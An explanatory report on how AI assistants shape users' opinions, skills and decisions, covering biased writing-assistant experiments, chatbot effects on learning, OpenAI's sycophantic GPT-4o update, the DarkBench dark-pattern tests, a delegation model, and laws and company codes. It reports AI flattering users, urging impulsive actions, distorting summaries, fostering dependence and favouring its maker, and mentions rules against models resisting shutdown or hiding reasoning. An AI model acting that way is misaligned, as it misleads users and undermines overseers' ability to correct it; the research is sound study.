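A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence them without their asking its opinion, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a verdict at least knows where it came from. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this influence, in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for social media, gave others one set up to argue against it, and gave the rest no assistant.

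*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's opinion as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards. Because different assistants promoted opposing opinions, having help can't by itself explain the change.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended this to other subjects, including the death penalty, fracking and voting rights, in two experiments with 2,582 people. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The shift occurred even among people who did not accept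 the suggested text, so people probably weren't changing their attitudes just to stay consistent with what they had written.

People can change their minds without losing autonomy, as when someone comes to oppose fracking after reading a good article about it. The assistant's suggestions may have contained good arguments too. But a reader knows that an article's author has a position, and can look for a reply from the other side. Most people in these experiments did not notice that the assistant was biased, so they had no reason to look for opposing arguments.

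Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that researchers tried warning people about the bias before or after they wrote, and neither warning prevented the shift. A warning about bias is harder to act on than a warning that an answer may be wrong, because users can look up the answer but have to work out for themselves which arguments the assistant left out.

The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, so the experiments show what a biased assistant can do, not how biased ordinary assistants are. They also surveyed participants soon after the writing, and a half-point shift in opinion may reverse within a week. But someone who writes with the same assistant every day would keep seeing the same suggestions, which could make the shift last.

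### Answers and hints in school mathematics

Effects on skill are easier to measure, because researchers can take the tool away and set a test. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam on similar ones without notes or laptops.

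The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, and a third group had a tutoring version instructed to give hints, not the full answer. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The table's figures are calculated from estimates in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

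| | Books and notes | Ordinary chatbot | Hint chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with the tool | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score, without it | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Compared with books and notes, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 percentage points but lowered exam scores by about 5. The hint chatbot raised practice scores much further and avoided the exam loss, so a designer choosing between the two chatbots would not have to give up immediate help to protect learning. But the hint chatbot's users did no better on the exam than students with books and notes, so their extra success in practice produced no measurable extra learning.

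Teachers had also given the hint chatbot the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think it more likely that students did badly on the exam because they had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" than because it had taught them wrong methods. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Its errors in reasoning lowered their scores on the practice problems, but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that never made a mistake could be just as bad for learning.

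Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the hint chatbot thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults at work may not have a teacher or a tutoring version of the software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

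According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, compared with 17 in the summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

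The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On average, people with AI learned less and got little in return, although all of them finished the second task and 4 of the 26 without AI ran out of time. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people's screens and found that individuals differed widely from these averages.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
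|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

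The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as people without AI, and the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. As a group, the higher scorers were no slower than the lower scorers. Among the lower scorers, only those who had the assistant write everything saved much time.

This doesn't prove that asking about concepts protects learning. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or skilled. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% score comes from two people.

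Other experiments show a similar pattern, again mostly among people who chose how to use the tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues (not the team that recorded mouse and keyboard use) with 1,222 participants. AI help improved their immediate work but lowered their later performance without it, enough to move an average person to about the 34th percentile. The harm fell mainly on people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

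The same paper describes an experiment in which Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall effect among 211 people. Those with access to an assistant scored higher on a later test taken without it, by enough to move an average person up to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. An ordinary chatbot can therefore help people learn if they use it for explanations. The study in Turkey provides the best evidence that designers can influence this, because the researchers, rather than the students, decided who got hints.

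### Whether losing a skill matters

Sharma and colleagues think that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need that skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values. People have always dropped skills that machines made unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who rely on satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars. Few people think this makes the sailors less free.

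The objection is strongest when the tool is reliable and the skill has no other use. Finding errors in code is different, because programmers need that skill to check what the AI writes. The checking rule from earlier shows how lacking it can lead to over-reliance. Suppose an AI assistant makes a mistake in 5% of its changes to a program, and each mistake costs $200. A skilled programmer spends five minutes checking a change, which is $5 of time, and catches 80% of mistakes. Checking prevents an average loss of $8 per change, so it is worthwhile. A programmer who never learned the skill spends 15 minutes, or $15 of time, and catches only 40%. Checking then prevents an average loss of only $4 per change, which is less than the time is worth, so it is sensible to accept every change unchecked.

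The same calculation also supports the objection. If the assistant's error rate falls to 1%, checking saves even the skilled programmer only $1.60 on average, and the skill no longer pays for itself on such changes. The skill would still be worth using on a change where a mistake could cost $2,000. As AI systems improve, fewer people may need the skill to check their work, but someone must still have it where errors are very expensive.

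It also matters who loses the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a beginner never becomes good. An expert has at least some idea of what they are giving up, but a beginner who lets an assistant do all the debugging can't easily tell whether they will still need that skill. Judging what one wants from life is even less likely to be a skill people can safely drop, since the woman with two job offers needs it to know whether the chatbot chose well.

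### What happens over months and years

None of these experiments can show how a person's skill changes over years of use. Shen and Tamkin's quiz came minutes after the tasks, and the Turkish students took each exam in the same session as the practice. A programmer who learned little about Trio in half an hour might learn the rest over the next month, or keep asking the assistant and never learn it. The experiments also mostly studied people learning something new, so they show little about whether experts lose skills they already have. Chat histories can cover several years, as the 52 donated ones did, but they don't include tests of what people can do alone.

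Outside experiments, people can also notice that they are becoming dependent and do something about it. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, all but one of whom used chatbots. Many described a repeating cycle. An invented fact, say, or a feeling that their own writing is getting worse makes a student aware of a risk. The student takes a precaution, such as checking every claim or no longer using the chatbot for certain tasks. The student then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, often that the chatbot saves time, and carries on until the next problem.

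Students who had learned English as a foreign language gave the further reason that the chatbot put them on more equal terms with native speakers. If they gave up the tool to protect their writing skills, they might be less able to get their ideas across, so strengthening one part of their autonomy would weaken another.

These are students' own accounts of their skills, and the Turkish students' mistaken impressions are a reason to treat such accounts with caution. But the interviews show that continued use is poor evidence of satisfaction. Some students kept using a tool they thought was weakening their abilities because they expected to fall behind colleagues who used it freely, and they spent time and effort limiting the damage.

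## How product metrics, competition and law shape the choice

A company that counted only visits would have taken those graduate students for satisfied customers.

Companies rely on counts of thumbs-up clicks and returning users because they are quick to collect. To compare two versions of a chatbot, a company can run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The company soon has these counts, but it doesn't learn how many people accepted a wrong answer, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

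### How a worse version can win a test

Suppose a company tests a new version of its chatbot that sounds more confident than the current one. It makes more mistakes, and users notice a smaller share of them. With either version, users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the replies that seem right to them and to 10% of those in which they notice a mistake.

| Per 1,000 replies | Current version | New version |
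|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 130 |
| Mistakes that users notice | 40 | 26 |
| Mistakes that users miss | 60 | 104 |
| Replies that seem right | 960 | 974 |
| Thumbs-up | 580 | 587 |

The new version gets more thumbs-up even though it makes 30 more mistakes. With 100,000 ratings of each version, a gap of 0.7 percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the company could run a careful test and still choose the worse product. This result doesn't depend on people enjoying flattery. If they do, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest, a version that also flattered them would have a larger lead.

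Ratings are more reliable when users can see an error, such as code that won't run. A company can also pay experts to grade a sample of replies, but this takes longer than counting clicks and is hard to do for personal advice.

Even a company that understands the problem may be reluctant to make its chatbot less agreeable on its own, because some users might switch to a rival that would flatter them anyway. Competition can also encourage accuracy, since a hospital that tests several products before buying one can compare their errors directly.

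### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI chose a version of GPT-4o that its users liked, then withdrew it within days. At the time, GPT-4o ran ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

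In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write replies to prompts, scores them using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

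Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly call the problem sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

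OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The update was flattering enough that the problem surfaced within days, but a milder change might have passed the same tests and stayed in place.

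OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. These measures address the weakness in the example above because they don't depend on users noticing what is wrong.

Two of OpenAI's other plans are less convincing. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but not with false beliefs they never recognize as false. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average. OpenAI also planned to let people choose from several personalities, which would help those who dislike flattery but let others choose it.

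### Tests for manipulative design

OpenAI says that it did not intend the update to have these effects. Designers can also manipulate people deliberately, using features known as dark patterns, such as making a subscription hard to cancel. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models from five companies for six behaviours that they classed as dark patterns. They used 660 prompts intended to provoke these behaviours and had three AI models judge the replies.

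| Behaviour | What counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful text, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person or something else other than a chatbot | 35% |
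| Brand bias | Favouring its own developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, but ordinary users would probably meet these behaviours much less often, because the researchers wrote the prompts to draw them out. The categories also differ in how clearly they involve manipulation. For example, a model may change a text's meaning because it summarises badly, and someone who asks for misinformation and gets it has not been tricked.

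Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed to favor" their developers' products. Their test can't establish this, because it measured the models' replies, not the developers' intentions. A model might learn to praise its maker from its training text without anyone planning it.

The results suggest developers have some control over these behaviours. The four Claude models from Anthropic had average rates of 30% to 36%, while the other ten models had rates of 48% to 61%. One of the three AI judges was itself a Claude model, which could have favoured its own family. The researchers found possible cases of biased judging, such as the Gemini judge rating Gemini models leniently for brand bias. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. Pulipaka and colleagues' 2026 benchmark found that newer models still tended to give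 in to users, but it measured sycophancy, not attempts to keep people talking.

### The argument against the chat format

Some critics argue that the chat format itself weakens users' agency, even if the replies are honest, because it hides the available choices and lets the system decide what to present.

Suppose a couple asks a chatbot how long their mortgage should last, and it recommends 30 years. A calculator with a slider would let them see that repaying $300,000 at 5% interest over 25 years instead would add about $143 to each monthly payment and save about $54,000 in total. The chatbot could tell them this too, but they would have to know to ask, and they would have to describe each change in words. With the slider, they could try ten options in a few seconds.

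The main reply is that people choose chat because it is accessible. Someone who has never used a mortgage calculator, doesn't know the technical terms or finds forms difficult can still describe a problem in their own words. Without the chatbot, that person might do no calculation at all, and would have less control over the decision. Figliè and colleagues found that managers reported a lower workload with chat than with a dashboard, which supports part of this reply.

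But people can choose only from the products on offer, and they may choose chat because it is easy to start using, before they know how good their decisions will be. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a chatbot could answer the couple's question and display the slider beside its reply. This would keep the product easy to start using and show the couple their other options.

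### What a provider would choose to sell

Adding a slider, an activity log or an approval screen costs money, so a provider has to decide which customers get these tools. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) presents an economic model of this decision.

The model has three participants: a provider, a user and an AI. The provider offers a menu of products, each with a price, an interface and a limit on how much of a task the AI may carry out. A richer interface has more tools for guiding and overseeing the AI and reduces the expected damage from the AI's errors. Users differ in how much they gain from delegating work, which Caro-Burnett calls their readiness. Each user knows her own readiness, but the provider doesn't. Only the AI has an estimate of its own reliability on the task.

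After the user picks a product, the AI either stops or offers to continue. If it offers, the user decides how much of the work to hand over, up to the product's limit.

The user and the AI apply different standards to this decision. Suppose the result is worth 1 to the user if she does the work herself and 1.5 if the AI does it perfectly. She would want to delegate only if the AI's errors would reduce that 1.5 by less than 0.5 on average. In the model, the AI values good work but ignores what the user could have achieved without it, so it offers to continue whenever the reduction would be less than 1.5. An AI whose errors would reduce the value by 1 therefore makes the offer, though its work would be worth only 0.5 to her. She can't tell this AI from a better one, so she has to decide based on the average result from all the AIs that would make the offer.

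The main result is that, under the most profitable menu, users with higher readiness get a product with at least as much autonomy and at least as rich an interface as users with lower readiness do. This holds under certain assumptions about how readiness and reliability are distributed. Users with the lowest readiness may get only a basic product that doesn't act for them. Autonomy and a richer interface go together because people who delegate more work gain more from tools that make the work accurate.

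On this model, the most autonomous products also have the best oversight tools, which is reassuring. But the provider has a commercial reason to limit its cheaper products, because customers who would have paid for a better one might buy a cheaper one if it could do more. A low limit on a product's autonomy therefore does not necessarily mean that the provider considers greater autonomy dangerous.

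Caro-Burnett also scored 35 AI products and deployments for autonomy and interface richness. The correlation between the two scores was 0.55 overall and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial ones. These figures illustrate the pattern but don't test the model, because Caro-Burnett selected the examples to show variation in design and scored them with ChatGPT's help.

The model leaves out much of what the experiments in earlier sections measured. It has only one provider, so a rival can't win customers with a more flattering or less restrictive product. Its users know how reliability varies among AIs, so they may delegate to a bad AI by bad luck, but never because they overestimate AI in general. If users did overestimate it, they would be willing to pay more, and the provider would have a reason not to correct them. The model also assumes that people perfectly do the work they don't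 delegate, that oversight tools take no effort to use, and that a user's readiness doesn't change with practice. PaperTrail's lower usability ratings and the effects of AI help on skills cast doubt on the last two assumptions.

Caro-Burnett suggests that a provider could change how it evaluates the AI. A hospital, for instance, might reward a claims-review AI for passing a claim to a person who would handle it better. The AI might then do less work while the user gained more, even with the same interface, limit and price. But the provider would have to know how well the person would have done, which thumbs-up ratings don't measure.

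### Legal rules on design

If providers profit from designs that serve users badly, the law can require different ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, must design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override their output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these.

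Awareness of automation bias would not have helped the insurance clerk in the earlier example, who already distrusted the AI summaries but had no time to read the full files. An employer could clearly warn staff about the bias and still set a workload that made checking impossible.

The Act has also banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Kran and colleagues describe the ban as covering techniques that push people into unwanted behaviour or deceive them into decisions in ways that impair their autonomy. The ban applies only where the AI causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so a chatbot that merely flatters people may fall outside it. It is also unclear how well the ban fits a case like the GPT-4o update, where the flattery probably came from training on users' ratings and not from a plan to manipulate anyone.

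In the United States, New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or another personal relationship. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start and then at least every three hours during continued use. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires such a notice where a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted features that encourage excessive use, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that part.

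### Whether notices and breaks work

Notices did little to protect people in the experiments described earlier. These notices included Liao and Sundar's warning icon, Cheng and colleagues' disclosure that an AI had written a reply, and warnings about a biased writing assistant. People who clicked Liao and Sundar's button to check the claims trusted the assistant less, but unlike the notices, the button required them to act.

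None of these experiments tested a reminder after hours of conversation or a suggestion to take a break, so they are only indirect evidence about the state laws. A reminder might still help a lonely teenager who has lost track of time, even if it wouldn't help an adult spot a false claim about ginger and cancer.

The three-hour interval limits what the reminders can do. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every evening spends more than 240 hours a year with it without seeing a three-hour reminder. That person would see New York's opening notice, but it mostly repeats something they already know. People can become dependent on a chatbot, or take its bad advice, even when they know it is a machine.

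### Rules that companies set for themselves

Voluntary standards can address the design of replies more directly. A standard described by the Emotional AI Lab has 29 recommended practices for AI that responds to people's emotions. It covers emotional dependency, manipulation and flattery meant to increase use, as well as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026), the code prohibits engineering models to deceive users or escape human control. The article also says that a model must leave a task unfinished if completing it would break the code's principles. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code also bars models from resisting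 shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

Access to a model's reasoning may help Microsoft's staff find faults, but it may help ordinary users less. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and slightly more of the wrong ones.

The code also prohibits anthropomorphising AI, which appears to go further than the rules guiding OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Claims Journal. Liao and Sundar's experiment gives some support for such a rule, since people found false health claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. But Microsoft could lose customers over it, since some people in Yazan and colleagues' survey said they would accept errors in exchange for a humanlike feel.

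Microsoft says it is willing to compromise on "ultimate generality, autonomy or capability" to make its models useful and safe. Its code is still a draft and will not guide its work on models until 2027. If customers then prefer a rival's more humanlike assistant, Microsoft will have a commercial reason to relax the code, and it will be free to do so because the code is its own.
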